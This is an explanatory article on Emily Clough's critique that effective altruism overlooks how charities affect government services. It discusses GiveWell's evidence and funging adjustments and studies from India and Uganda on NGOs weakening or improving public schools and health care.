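# Emily Clough's critique of effective altruism's political blind spot

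## Emily Clough, her essay and the charity recommendations it criticised

The political scientist Emily Clough published her essay *Effective altruism's political blind spot* in *Boston Review*, a US magazine of politics and ideas, on 14 July 2015. She argues that effective altruists choose charities using evidence about the people a programme serves, which leaves out the programme's effects on the government services around it. In the worst case, she says, a good charity draws the most attentive users away from state schools and clinics, the government faces less pressure to run them well, and the people who still depend on them end up worse off.

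Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Clough did not dispute that its favoured programmes work for the people who receive them. In the passages that a philosophy blog reprinted under the title Leiter Reports' *More on “Effective [sic] Altruism”…*, she grants that the usual studies are good at measuring a programme's direct effects on its intended recipients, and that state services may be performing poorly and short of money. But she argues that most poor people in many developing countries still rely on those services, so a small decline in them could matter more than a large gain among a charity's own users. She calls effects like this, which fall on the government bodies around a programme, institutional.

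### Clough's career

After graduating from Swarthmore College in 2003, Clough spent five years working with non-profits and social enterprises on international development, Fair Trade and conflict resolution, according to her Northeastern University faculty profile. She then went to Harvard, where she was a doctoral student in government when she wrote the essay. Her CV of August 2024 lists a year of funded fieldwork in 2013, a PhD in May 2017, a year of teaching at Bowdoin College, and a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society in 2017–18. She is now an assistant professor at Northeastern University in Boston.

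Clough mainly studies non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and public services in India. The NGOs here are charities that provide or support services such as schooling or health care. Her dissertation, *Exit, Voice, and Resources* (2017), examines how these organisations affect the state's performance. "Exit" means leaving a poor service for another provider, and "voice" means staying and pressing for it to improve. Her 2015 essay had already used both ideas.

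Her other research deals with similar questions. According to *Emily Clough*, a Stanford PACS profile from her fellowship year, much of it examines what happens when private bodies take on jobs that custom or law gives to the state. One example is private certification of goods from countries where governments barely enforce their own labour and environmental rules. The profile also lists the "political and institutional blind spots" of effective altruism among her topics, along with cocoa farming in Ghana and child labour in Brazil.

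### Effective altruism in 2015

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a September 2015 article in the *London Review of Books*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan described the organisations of the young and fast-growing movement. Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, had started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give away at least a tenth of their future income. By 2015 its members had pledged more than $400 million, most of it money they had yet to earn. A second Oxford group, 80,000 Hours, gave career advice, and early on it suggested that some graduates could do more good as bankers who donate than as charity workers. GiveWell, founded in the United States by two people from the hedge-fund industry, researched charities and told donors which ones to support.

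These groups counted benefits in the same way. MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, which Srinivasan was reviewing, measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction. In Srinivasan's example, antiretroviral drugs for a 40-year-old with AIDS might raise the quality of five years of life from 0.5 to 0.9 and add five more years at 0.9, for a total gain of 6.5 QALYs. Curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 might raise the quality of fifty years from 0.4 to 1, a gain of 30 QALYs. Both sums count only benefits to the patient. If the treatment also made the local government clinic better or worse, someone would have to add another term and find evidence to estimate it.

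MacAskill also tells donors to think counterfactually, which means asking what would happen if they did not act. Put in those terms, Clough's objection is that what a charity achieves depends partly on what the government would have done without it, and on how the government responds to it.

### GiveWell's list and the evidence behind it

Clough named GiveWell and Giving What We Can as organisations that rely heavily on randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign people or places by chance to receive a programme or not, then compare outcomes. To test bed nets, researchers might randomly choose half of a few hundred villages to receive nets, then count malaria cases in all of them. The two halves should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If 30 in 100 children then catch malaria in the villages without nets and 18 in 100 in the villages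 with them, the researchers attribute the difference of 12 cases per 100 children to the nets. Dividing the programme's cost by the number of cases or deaths it prevents gives a figure that donors can compare across charities. MacAskill estimated that saving a life with bed nets costs about $3,400.

GiveWell published its last annual list before Clough's essay, *Our updated top charities*, in December 2014. The list had four charities on it, and GiveWell also advised donors how to divide each $7.50 they gave.

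| Charity | What it does | GiveWell's estimate of value per dollar | Suggested share of $7.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | Pays for insecticide-treated bed nets | 5–10 times cash transfers | $5.00 |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative | Supports treatment for parasitic worms | 5–10 times cash transfers (for deworming in general) | $1.00 |
| GiveDirectly | Gives money to very poor households, with no conditions | The yardstick for the others | $1.00 |
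| Deworm the World Initiative | Advises governments that run deworming programmes | 10–20 times cash transfers | $0.50 |

Giving What We Can's *Our recommended charities for the year* (2014) listed three of the same charities, with Project Healthy Children in place of GiveDirectly.

The case for each of the three kinds of programme was different. Bed nets had a high estimated value per dollar, and the Against Malaria Foundation's follow-up surveys generally indicated that people used them. GiveWell had stopped seeking new money for the foundation at the end of 2013 because the foundation was struggling to spend what it had, but recommended it again once it had agreed large distributions in Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For deworming, a new study by Kevin Croke of an earlier randomised trial had found large long-term benefits, although GiveWell had also found major problems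 in some of the studies it once used to judge the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. Cash transfers had the lowest estimated value per dollar, but they benefited poor people most directly, and GiveWell was more confident in GiveDirectly's impact than in that of any other charity on the list.

Clough wrote that effective altruists, by treating RCTs as the best evidence available, had "prioritized certainty". GiveWell's advice does not quite fit that description, because GiveWell was willing to act on an uncertain estimate. It recommended giving two-thirds of the money to bed nets and about an eighth to the charity it was surest of, and it called its own cost-effectiveness figures "non-robust". The December post gives some support to Clough's other charge, that the estimates cover too narrow a range of effects. The risks it lists for the Against Malaria Foundation are the difficulty of working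 in Congo, slow agreement on new distributions, and mosquitoes' resistance to the insecticide. It does not list harm to a government's own malaria programme, but the post is a digest of longer reviews, so the omission is only suggestive.

The post does discuss governments in connection with the Deworm the World Initiative, which lobbied them to run deworming programmes and gave them technical help rather than treating children itself. Much of its work in India in 2014 went into planning a single national deworming day with the new government. GiveWell counted the charity's influence on public money as a benefit and included it in its high estimate for the charity. So GiveWell was already willing to credit a charity with a good effect on the state, at least when that effect was the charity's stated aim. Clough was asking about unintended and possibly harmful effects.

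The sums were small compared with official aid. GiveWell expected to influence about $7.5 million from ordinary donors over the following four months. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, planned to give the four charities another $13.25 million. A year later it announced grants to the same four.

### The *Boston Review* forum

Clough wrote her essay in response to a debate in the same magazine, Boston Review. On 1 July 2015 the magazine published *The logic of effective altruism* by the philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 paper "Famine, Affluence and Morality" had supplied much of the movement's moral argument. Singer held that meeting even the lowest acceptable ethical standard requires people with money or time to spare to give away a good deal of it to help others. He opened with a former student who had gone to Wall Street to have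 more to give away. HistPhil, a blog on the history of philanthropy, lists eleven respondents in *In The Boston Review* (2015), among them the economists Daron Acemoglu and Angus Deaton and the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein.

Some of the forum grew out of a Stanford conference with Singer that April. Stanford PACS's *PACS scholars on effective altruism* (2015) names three of its scholars who later wrote for the magazine. Clough also spoke at Stanford that month. Her talk, "NGOs, the State, and Service Provision", was part of a conference on giving for global poverty relief. She was not one of the forum's eleven respondents, and her essay came out separately, two weeks after Singer's. Singer's forum reply discusses all eleven by name and does not mention her.

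Several other critics made similar objections that summer. Acemoglu feared that when charities take over services people expect from the state, it becomes harder to build trust in the state and to develop its ability to do other things. Rubenstein argued that the movement excluded poor people from its ranks, although further progress against poverty would depend on working with activists in poor countries and following their lead. Srinivasan complained that effective altruists treat the political and economic order as fixed and ignore the forces in it that keep people poor.

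Philosophers group these arguments as the institutional critique, which holds that effective altruism neglects the political and economic institutions that cause poverty. The dispute continues, and Freiman (2025) argues in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* that the prevailing versions of the critique are mistaken.

Acemoglu's objection is the closest to Clough's, and it drew a quick rebuttal. In *Is There a Conflict Between Altruism and Economic Growth?* (2015), on the libertarian blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Matt Zwolinski complained that Acemoglu had offered no evidence. Zwolinski thought it just as plausible that a thriving civil society would make good government easier.

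Clough's essay is harder to dismiss in that way because she explains how the damage would happen. When an efficient NGO opens near a government school or clinic, the people who switch to it are those who were paying attention to quality. They are also the people most likely to have watched over the state service and pushed for improvements. Once they leave, officials face less pressure, and the service gets worse for everyone who stayed. Clough calls this skimming. A researcher can test the argument by going to a district and checking who left, whether they used to complain, and whether teachers or nurses began to slacken afterwards. Whatever one thinks of Acemoglu's broader worry about trust, Clough's mechanism fails if the families who leave were never the ones making demands, or if officials ignored them anyway.

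Skimming requires a rival service that people can move to, such as an NGO school near a government one. None of the four charities on GiveWell's list ran schools or clinics of that kind as its main business. For bed nets, Clough had a looser version of the argument in mind, in which a distribution unintentionally reduces the political pressure on a government to build a better malaria programme of its own. That can happen without anyone leaving a clinic, so it is a different claim that needs different evidence.

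### Later work on the subject

Clough gave talks titled "Effective Altruism's Blind Spot" at the University of St Andrews in March 2016 and at Yale that May, and in 2018 she was a guest lecturer in a Stanford course on effective altruism. A textbook, *Applied Ethics: An Impartial Introduction* (Hackett, 2021), reprinted an excerpt from her 2015 essay. The essay is the only published work on her 2024 CV that is explicitly about effective altruism, but the CV also lists a working paper, "Evidentiary Myopia in Effective Altruism: A Snag in the Quest for Effectiveness", and research in progress on philanthropy and systemic change.

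She has since worked mostly on the essay's underlying question about NGOs and the state. *The Inadequacy of Resources Without Reform* (2018), a draft paper, cites the essay for the concern that NGOs that build their own schools and clinics may hold back state-run ones, then turns to charities that work inside government schools. Her book manuscript, *Schooling the State: How NGOs Shape Public Service Delivery in India*, was under review at the University of Michigan Press in August 2024. Her Northeastern profile still describes it as a project and lists no published book.

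## What a randomised trial of a charity can miss

Clough's argument begins with measurement. In the passages on Leiter Reports, the first half of it has four steps:

1. Effective altruists treat RCTs as the best available evidence about which charities work.
2. RCTs measure a programme's near effects on its intended recipients.
3. Effects on government services mostly fall on other people, or appear after the researchers have stopped measuring.
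4. Charity rankings that rest on RCTs therefore leave those effects out.

The claim about RCTs as the best evidence described GiveWell fairly in 2015 and for some years afterwards. Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist’s Political Problem*, noted that in 2018 GiveWell still chose every charity it recommended largely on the evidence of trials. GiveWell has since added other kinds of evidence. For *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, its staff used a household survey from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) to compare families living near each other on opposite sides of a province border, where only one province had recently had a net campaign. The campaigns reduced malaria infections and children's overall risk of death. Deaths from all causes are a broader measure than malaria infections because they would include some of the harm if a campaign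 had badly disrupted local clinics.

In Clough's bed-net example, a trial would record the fall in malaria but would probably miss any loss of pressure on the government. The earlier figures were 30 cases per 100 children without nets and 18 per 100 with them. If the government then let its spraying programme lapse, and 4 more children in every 100 fell ill in both groups, the figures would rise to 34 and 22, but the difference would still be 12.

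A small trial might not produce the political effect. Giving nets to a few hundred villages is unlikely to change what voters demand of a health ministry, but supplying most of a country's nets might.

### An invented village

In an invented example, a village has 100 pupils, who all attend the government school and all score 50 on a test. An NGO opens a school with 30 places, every family applies, and the NGO fills the places by lottery. A year later, the 30 winners score 60. The government school has got worse, and the 70 pupils still there score 45.

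| | Pupils | Score before | Score after | Change per pupil | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGO school | 30 | 50 | 60 | +10 | +300 |
| Government school | 70 | 50 | 45 | −5 | −350 |
| Whole village | 100 | 50 | 49.5 | −0.5 | −50 |

An evaluator who compares winners with losers finds a gain of 15 points, but the winners have gained only 10. The other 5 are points the losers lost, so the evaluator has counted a harm as a benefit. If scores at the government school fell to 40 instead, the NGO would appear to have raised scores by 20. The lottery makes the two groups alike at the start, but the comparison also assumes that the losers score as the winners would have without the NGO school. That assumption fails because the new school has lowered the losers' scores.

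Researchers can fix this with more randomisation. They could take 200 such villages, choose 100 at random to receive an NGO school, and test every child in all 200. The average score would be 50 in the villages without an NGO school and 49.5 in the villages with one. Pupils in government schools would average 45 in the villages with an NGO school and 50 in the others. Clough therefore objects to what researchers measure and for how long, not to random assignment.

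Even this larger study would miss some effects. If the government schools took five years to decline, researchers who left after two would not see it. Adding more villages would not reveal damage to a national ministry, because that damage would affect both groups alike. To detect it, the researchers would need to compare countries, but as Lechterman points out, nobody can randomly assign citizens to countries with different public health systems.

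*Effective Altruism's Blind Spot* (2026), a commentary in the journal *Progress in Development Studies*, describes a real parallel, a cash-transfer programme in the Philippines. It was written by Dirk-Jan Koch of the International Institute of Social Studies in The Hague and Martijn Klop, a board member of Effective Altruism Netherlands. A World Bank evaluation found that the programme, which the Bank had helped to develop, cut stunting among participants' children by 40%. Other World Bank researchers later found that stunting had risen by 34% among children in families outside the programme. The increase was largest in remote villages where many households received the money. Food prices there had risen, with eggs up by a quarter.

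Koch and Klop say the harm almost completely offset the benefit, but that can't be determined from the two percentages without the number of children in each group. The harm also came through food prices, and the programme was not one of GiveWell's charities. The case supports Clough's point about measurement but neither supports nor weakens her claim about governments.

### GiveWell's adjustments for leverage and funging

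Besides using trial results and costs, GiveWell estimates how governments and other funders will respond to a grant. If a charity's spending leads others to put money into the same programme, GiveWell calls the effect leverage. If the charity pays for something that others would have funded, and their money goes elsewhere, it calls the effect funging, from "fungibility".

Lechterman quotes GiveWell's November 2016 report on the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets. In it, GiveWell admitted to having "little sense of how important a concern" it was that donations might displace government health spending. A year later, GiveWell began to include explicit estimates of leverage and funging (how much donations draw in or displace other funders' spending) for every charity it recommended.

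GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains the method with a hypothetical charity that buys $5,000 worth of pills. This leads the government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. GiveWell credits the charity with the difference, 750 lives for $5,000, or about $6.67 a life. Its oldest method would have divided the full $10,000 by 1,000 lives, giving $10 a life. Compared with the oldest method, the new one doubled the estimated value per dollar of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which uses donated drugs and government staff. It lowered the Against Malaria Foundation's by a fifth, because other funders sometimes paid for net distributions that the foundation had considered but not funded.

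GiveWell now estimates funging place by place. *Against Malaria Foundation*, GiveWell's account of a $96 million grant for nets in December 2024, describes how. Staff looked at how the two main foreign funders, the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative, had changed their spending since the foundation entered each country. They also interviewed officials at both funders and in national malaria programmes. They then guessed the chance that someone else would have paid for the nets. The final deduction is smaller than that chance because it allows for the good that the displaced money would do elsewhere.

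| Grant | Chance that another funder would have paid | Deduction from estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Nets in Chad, December 2024 | 25% | 16% |
| Nets in four Nigerian states, December 2024 | 20% | 15% |
| Nets in Kasaï-Oriental, DRC, December 2024 | 15% | 10–11% |
| Delivery of nets in Ituri, DRC, August 2025 | 5% | 4% |

The Ituri figure is low because of cuts in US aid. GiveWell (2026) first put the chance at 15%, then lowered it once the Global Fund was struggling to keep its existing promises.

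A grant's effect can depend heavily on how other funders respond to it. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the DRC. The money will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) counts only about 46 million as additional. GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend about $115 million on delivering nets, money it would otherwise have spent on both buying and delivering them. Each additional net therefore costs GiveWell's donors about $6, twice what they would pay if all 92 million were additional.

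These estimates rest on judgement. When a reader of GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) asked why it had chosen a 20% chance in one case rather than 1% or 80%, a staff member replied that such figures are "necessarily subjective guesses". Still, GiveWell once admitted ignorance and has since halved the number of nets it credits to a grant, so Clough's complaint that such effects seldom enter the calculations is weaker than it was in 2015.

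### Whether spending reflects political pressure

An adjustment for spending covers only part of what worried Clough. In the invented village, a teacher could stop preparing lessons because no parent complains, and still draw the same salary. The government would spend as much on its school as it did before the NGO arrived, so the deduction for funging would be zero, even though 70 children had lost 5 points each.

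The money GiveWell worries about displacing is also mostly foreign. For a malaria-drug programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, GiveWell estimates a zero chance that the government would step in and a 20% chance that one of the two big foreign funders would. In Togo, it puts the foreign funders' chance at 65%. It also thought that governments in the DRC were very unlikely to pay for nets in Ituri or Kasaï-Oriental.

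Those are judgements about how governments behave now, after years of donors paying for malaria control. If the donors' presence is one reason nobody presses officials to pay, then a government's failure to contribute is part of the harm. GiveWell's model counts the same failure in the charity's favour, because there is no government money to displace.

Governments may have other reasons, such as a lack of money, and GiveWell does not always know what they are. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* (2025), on a net campaign in Ondo State, Nigeria, lists the state's failure to contribute among the things its staff do not fully understand. In 2024 GiveWell gave the Center for Global Development, a think tank, $197,000 to investigate why other funders do not already pay for such cheap and effective programmes (GiveWell, *Center for Global Development*, 2024). The plan included interviews with health-ministry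 officials.

A trial can also miss effects that emerge over time. GiveWell wrote that, for the December 2024 grant, it had not modelled whether other funders would come to expect its help and plan around it. It now expects to provide about two-thirds of the money for net campaigns in the DRC between 2027 and 2029, and it acknowledges that others might cut their own commitments in response, then or later. In its December 2025 self-review, *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, GiveWell scored its progress on understanding its effects on other funders at 5 out of 10. It had postponed most of that work to deal with the US aid cuts.

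The same review includes a question very close to Clough's, whether GiveWell's funding weakens the routine systems that deliver health supplies outside campaigns. For nets, routine distribution mainly means handing them out at antenatal and vaccination visits. GiveWell has discussed routine distribution with malaria experts, but the review contains no answer on whether the campaigns weaken it.

GiveWell rates the DRC grant at about 16 times its benchmark and was funding programmes that scored at least 6. The missing harm to government services would therefore have to cancel more than 60% of the estimated benefit to change the decision. A three-year net campaign seems unlikely to do that much damage. Decades of dependence on donors might, and GiveWell has not modelled effects on that timescale. A charity that scored 7 would fall below 6 after a much smaller loss.

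### Later objections from Joyce and from Koch and Klop

In *Assessing Evidence for Purposes of Effective Altruism* (2023), Kathryn Joyce, then a researcher at Princeton, cites Clough among earlier critics but says her own argument is distinct from theirs. Joyce doubts that the effects a trial captures will happen again elsewhere, whereas Clough doubts that trials capture all of a programme's important effects.

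A sound trial establishes that a programme worked where researchers tested it. To predict that it will work elsewhere, Joyce argues, donors need to know how it works and whether the new place has the conditions it depends on. Pooling many trials does not solve this, because an average can hide large differences. Head Start, a free US preschool programme, has a modest average effect nationally, but is highly effective at some sites and does almost nothing at others. Acetaminophen reduces fevers in nearly everyone because human bodies are similar in the relevant way, and Joyce thinks few anti-poverty programmes can rely on that kind of similarity. She wants effective altruists to ask what will work in a particular place, using local knowledge as well as trials.

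Bed nets are more like the fever drug than the preschool, though their effects still vary. GiveWell estimates that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on location. GiveWell also lowered its estimate of how many people in Ituri would use their nets, so it already does some of what Joyce recommends. But Joyce's approach alone would not resolve Clough's objection, because researchers could study a district's schools and politics closely to predict the benefit to recipients and still leave the effects on everyone else out of the total.

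Koch and Klop are closer to Clough's position. They argue that effective altruists have become good at counting beneficial side effects but have not applied the same rigour to harmful ones, and so systematically underestimate harm. GiveWell deducts only 2% from the value of GiveDirectly's cash transfers for possible psychological harm to neighbours who receive nothing. It also considered whether GiveDirectly might delay national social-security programmes, and decided the question was not especially pertinent to that charity.

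On health, Koch and Klop point to well-paid project jobs that draw doctors and nurses out of public service. They also cite a Nigerian study in which each extra dollar of HIV aid per person was associated with a fall of 8% to 31% in the probability of receiving routine vaccinations. Clough had this kind of institutional effect in mind, although the study found a correlation and concerned HIV aid, a much larger undertaking than handing out nets.

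They mistakenly cite the 2018 post on leverage when they object that GiveWell often assumes a fourfold difference in value between its own programmes and other government spending. The only four-to-one comparison in that post is between the 1,000 lives and the 250 lives in the pill example. By 2024 GiveWell was assuming a larger difference, about twentyfold, valuing other government spending at about 5% of what the same money achieves in its malaria-drug programme.

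A handful of cases is too few to show that the underestimate is systematic, and in several of them GiveWell had made some allowance for the harm. But the 2018 post does contain an imbalance of the kind Koch and Klop describe. GiveWell wrote that its model left out the chance that a government would eventually take over a programme once a charity had shown its value. It still gave that possibility some weight informally, and one new charity received extra money partly because of it. GiveWell mentions no similar allowance in the post for a government that does less because a charity is there.

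Koch and Klop recommend that charities routinely track people outside their programmes and the condition of public services, and make more use of interviews and community complaints. They also want GiveWell to mark down its estimates wherever a harm is plausible but hard to quantify. The markdown for lost political pressure would be a guess until researchers measured what happens to government schools and clinics when a charity arrives.

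## Whether charities weaken government services by drawing people away

Skimming, as Clough describes it, involves five steps, and the harm follows only if all five happen. In the passages on Leiter Reports, she presents this only as a worst case.

| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| An NGO opens a school or clinic that works better than the government's | The NGO's service is no better, or local people do not think it is |
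| The people who pay most attention to quality move to it | The NGO fills its places by lottery, or seeks out the poorest families |
| Those people used to monitor the government service and press for improvements | They never complained, or they go on complaining after they leave |
| Officials and staff come under less pressure | They always ignored complaints, or they work well without them |
| The government service gets worse for those who remain | Smaller classes, or an example to copy, make up for the lost pressure |

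The ideas of exit and voice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. An unhappy customer who leaves a shop puts pressure on it, because it loses income. A government school loses little when a family leaves if its budget and teachers' salaries don't depend on how many pupils it has. Complaints may then be the main pressure on the school, and a family that has left has less reason to complain.

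Research from West Africa gives this idea some support. *The Lessons Private Schools Teach* (Davies, 2017) cites work by Lauren MacLean, who found that people in rural Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire who received public services were more likely to take part in politics. Jaimie Bleck found the same of parents in Mali who sent their children to government schools. Both findings suggest that people who use a service have a reason to defend it. But people who use public services may differ in other ways from those who don't, so these comparisons can't establish what happens when a particular family leaves a public service.

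### Clough's fieldwork in Rajasthan and Punjab

In her dissertation, Clough tried to work out when NGOs damage government services and when they improve them. Other scholars had documented cases of both without explaining the difference. She spent 14 months in rural and semi-urban India, comparing the effects of education NGOs on government schools in Rajasthan and Punjab.

Clough says the effect depends on the teachers and local officials who deal directly with the public. Where they tried to provide a good service, NGOs improved government schools through what she calls a "learning effect". Other staff engaged in rent-seeking, the use of a public post for private gain, which for Clough includes drawing a salary without doing the work. The result then depended on how the NGO worked. Sometimes the government schools did not adopt the NGO's resources, and nothing changed. In other cases the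 NGO gave families an alternative, and the government schools declined as parents' informal checks on them weakened.

That decline requires parallel provision, in which an NGO runs its own schools or clinics beside those of the state. Under partnered provision, the NGO works to improve government schools or clinics from inside, so families have no new ones to switch to. Clough's CV (2024) lists a working paper on parallel provision, "Learning for the Industrious; Latitude for the Idle", and the title is a fair summary of her finding.

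Clough's 2015 essay describes a worst case without saying where to expect it. Her dissertation narrows the claim to places where an NGO runs a rival service and public staff are already shirking. Conscientious teachers do not need parents to watch them, so they can lose their most demanding parents and still learn from the NGO's school. The same charity could therefore help one government school and harm another nearby.

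Clough infers that the overall effect is regressive, because NGOs strengthen the better government schools and weaken the worse ones. Suppose average test scores rise from 60 to 65 at a good school and fall from 40 to 35 at a weak one. The average for the two is still 50, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 30. This hurts the poorest children in particular only if they are concentrated in the worst schools, which is likely but is a separate claim.

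A researcher who spends months around schools can learn the order of events, ask parents why they left, and notice conditions that a survey would miss. Clough's work is therefore good evidence that skimming can happen, and a reasonable basis for a theory of when it does. It is much weaker evidence of how often skimming happens or how much damage it does. NGOs choose where to work, so nearby government schools may already have been changing differently from other schools. Teachers' motives are also hard to judge separately from their schools' results. If a researcher classes teachers as rent-seekers partly because their school is bad, the classification itself creates part of the link between rent-seeking and bad schools. In Punjab, Clough gathered her evidence two years after the NGO had left, and had to reconstruct much of what happened from people's memories.

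Clough also cites older studies of displacement, which occurs when a government reduces its spending, staff or effort on a service because a charity provides it. In El Salvador, India and Uganda, governments rarely took over services that NGOs had begun to provide. In Bangladesh, where NGOs became especially large providers, the state's own services remained limited. But NGOs may have grown so large there because the state was doing little, and a government that fails to take over a charity's school has not necessarily let its own schools get worse.

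### A school voucher lottery in Andhra Pradesh

The economists Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman tested the last step, whether the service gets worse for those who remain, in the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 180 villages that each had at least one private school, they invited parents of government-school pupils to apply for vouchers to pay private-school fees. They then chose 90 of the villages at random for the programme and held a lottery among the applicants there. According to J-PAL's *School Choice in Andhra Pradesh, India*, a summary from a network of researchers who run randomised trials, 3,097 households applied in the programme villages, 1,980 won a voucher and 1,210 used it.

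As in the larger version of the invented village study, Muralidharan and Sundararaman could compare children who stayed in government schools in the programme villages with similar children in the 90 villages without vouchers. They found no evidence of harm to applicants who lost the lottery, to government-school pupils whose parents did not apply, or to pupils already in private schools. Averaged across all subjects, the lottery winners scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than the losers, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile, but they did no better in maths or Telugu, the main local language.

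The result counts against the idea that government schools get worse whenever families leave, but it is a weak test of skimming. The lottery removed only some of the interested families, chosen at random, whereas an NGO school open to everyone might take nearly all of them. On average, only about 13 households per village used a voucher. Every village also had a private school before the experiment, so the most demanding parents who could afford the fees may already have left government schools.

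The political scientist Emmerich Davies went back to the programme villages in 2013, five years after the lottery, to find out whether leaving government schools had changed people's politics. Davies surveyed 1,202 households that had entered the lottery, both winners and losers. If exit makes people withdraw from public life, the winners should have been less active. They were about as likely as the losers to belong to a political party, attend its meetings, canvass for it or go to village assemblies. More than 90% of all respondents said they intended to vote in the next state and national elections, with no difference between the two groups.

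The winners were also more comfortable with private companies providing services such as health and education. They said they would accept about 15% less cash than the losers in place of subsidised food. In the 2017 draft, Davies also reported that when winners needed something from the government, such as a hospital admission, they relied less on state officials and more on go-betweens outside the state. In interviews they often mentioned private-school teachers and principals. In the published version (2023), Davies puts more weight on the winners' greater comfort with the private sector, and reports that both groups had similar levels of contact with government officials.

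These findings weaken Clough's claim that people who leave government services stop pressing for improvements, but they do not refute it. Davies asked mostly about parties, elections and associations, while Clough's argument depends on everyday monitoring. A mother can vote in every election and still stop checking whether the teacher at her son's old school turns up. Of the activities Davies reported, village assemblies came closest to this kind of monitoring. Any effect of leaving is also harder to detect because, after five years, only about half of the winners' children were in private schools, and a fifth of the losers' children were too.

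People who are content to buy schooling and food privately may eventually care less about what the government provides. Davies found no sign of that yet. The winners considered public services just as important in the coming elections as the losers did.

### Health workers hired away in Uganda

The clearest evidence that an NGO can damage a government service comes from a case in which the NGO took the staff, so users never had the chance to leave. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) covers 127 poor rural villages. In June 2010 one of the world's largest NGOs began work in 66 of them, chosen at random. It recruited one local person per village to visit homes part-time, give health advice and supply basic medicines. The government had started almost the same service a year earlier, but had found and kept a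 worker in only 73 of the 127 villages.

Government health workers were unpaid volunteers, while the NGO's workers earned about $19 a month by selling household goods such as soap on their visits. The NGO did not screen out government workers, who tended to be the best applicants. It hired the government health worker in about half of the villages that had one.

By the end of 2012, households in villages that had started with a government worker were 13.8 percentage points (23%) less likely to have received care from any health worker in the past year if the NGO had arrived. In villages that had started with no health worker, the NGO greatly increased the number of households receiving care. Deserranno and colleagues then divided the villages by whom the NGO had hired.

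| Village before the NGO arrived | Whom the NGO hired | Change in share of households receiving care | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government health worker | A new worker | +33 points | −84 |
| One government health worker | That worker | −24 points | +64 |
| One government health worker | Someone else | +7 points (not statistically significant) | −39 |

Care got worse even though the same person was still visiting homes, now with pay. The NGO paid for sales, not for health visits. Deserranno and colleagues estimate from other surveys that its workers spent roughly three to five hours a week on free health services, compared with about ten for government volunteers. The volunteers who applied to the NGO also cared more about money than those who did not. Nobody replaced the workers who left, because the local health centres were badly short of staff and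 did not track resignations.

The villages the NGO entered were chosen at random, but the workers it hired were not, so the difference between the last two rows of the table is less certain than the overall fall in care. The NGO tended to hire the government worker in smaller villages, which may have had fewer qualified people. *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (2025), the published version of the study, reports that the NGO complemented government care where there were more skilled workers.

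They also found that in villages without a government health worker, the NGO's arrival made the local school 5 percentage points less likely to have opened at all in the previous week, from a starting level of 89%. They suspect that the NGO was giving teachers part-time work, but they had no data on teachers to confirm it.

The study supports Clough's broader claim that a charity can seriously harm the public service beside it. It does not support skimming, because the harm did not depend on who complained or who left. It also complicates her account of where charities do harm. In her Indian cases, NGOs did harm where public staff were shirking and helped where they were conscientious. In Uganda, the harm occurred in villages where the government had found a willing volunteer, and the largest gains came where it had found nobody. A charity that used Clough's findings to seek out places with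 diligent public staff could hire those staff away if it paid more than the government.

On balance, the NGO seems to have saved lives. If the 66 villages it entered were equal in size, and it hired the government worker in half of the 36 that had one, then infant deaths fell by an average of about 31 per 1,000 births, based on the figures in the table. A donor who saw only that average would be right to support the programme, but would miss a harm that the NGO could have reduced by not recruiting government workers. Deserranno and colleagues could not study longer-term effects because the NGO expanded into all the villages after the final survey.

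Charities and donors can also take officials' time without hiring them. PDRI-DevLab (2026), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Ugandan officials who received higher allowances for work on aid projects put more effort into those projects and spent fewer hours on their regular government duties. Governments sometimes also shift their own resources away from regions that receive aid projects, according to working papers on Ghana and on Chinese aid in Africa cited by Deserranno and colleagues. In rural Uganda the government could not have done so, because it did not know where its own health workers were.

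### Deaton, Temkin and the effect of aid on governments

The economist Angus Deaton makes a broader argument about outside aid in *The Great Escape* (2013), which the philosopher Alida Liberman reconstructs in *Medical Crowdfunding, Political Marginalization, and Government Responsiveness*. On her reconstruction, Deaton argues that a country cannot end extreme poverty for good unless its government responds to its citizens, and that governments respond only as far as they depend on citizens for taxes, votes and other support. He concludes that aid makes governments less responsive and poverty harder to end, because large amounts of it let a government survive without that support.

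Deaton's argument concerns governments that stop needing their citizens' taxes, while Clough's concerns citizens who stop needing government services, so the two can apply to different charities. A network of NGO schools that gives the state no money does little to reduce its need for taxes, but it could still draw the parents who complain away from government schools. Liberman's example, online fundraising for medical bills in rich countries, is closer to Clough's worry about bed nets. Liberman suggests that when private donations cover people's bills, voters may see less need for public health care and stop demanding it. Liberman calls the assumptions behind this controversial and does not try to prove them.

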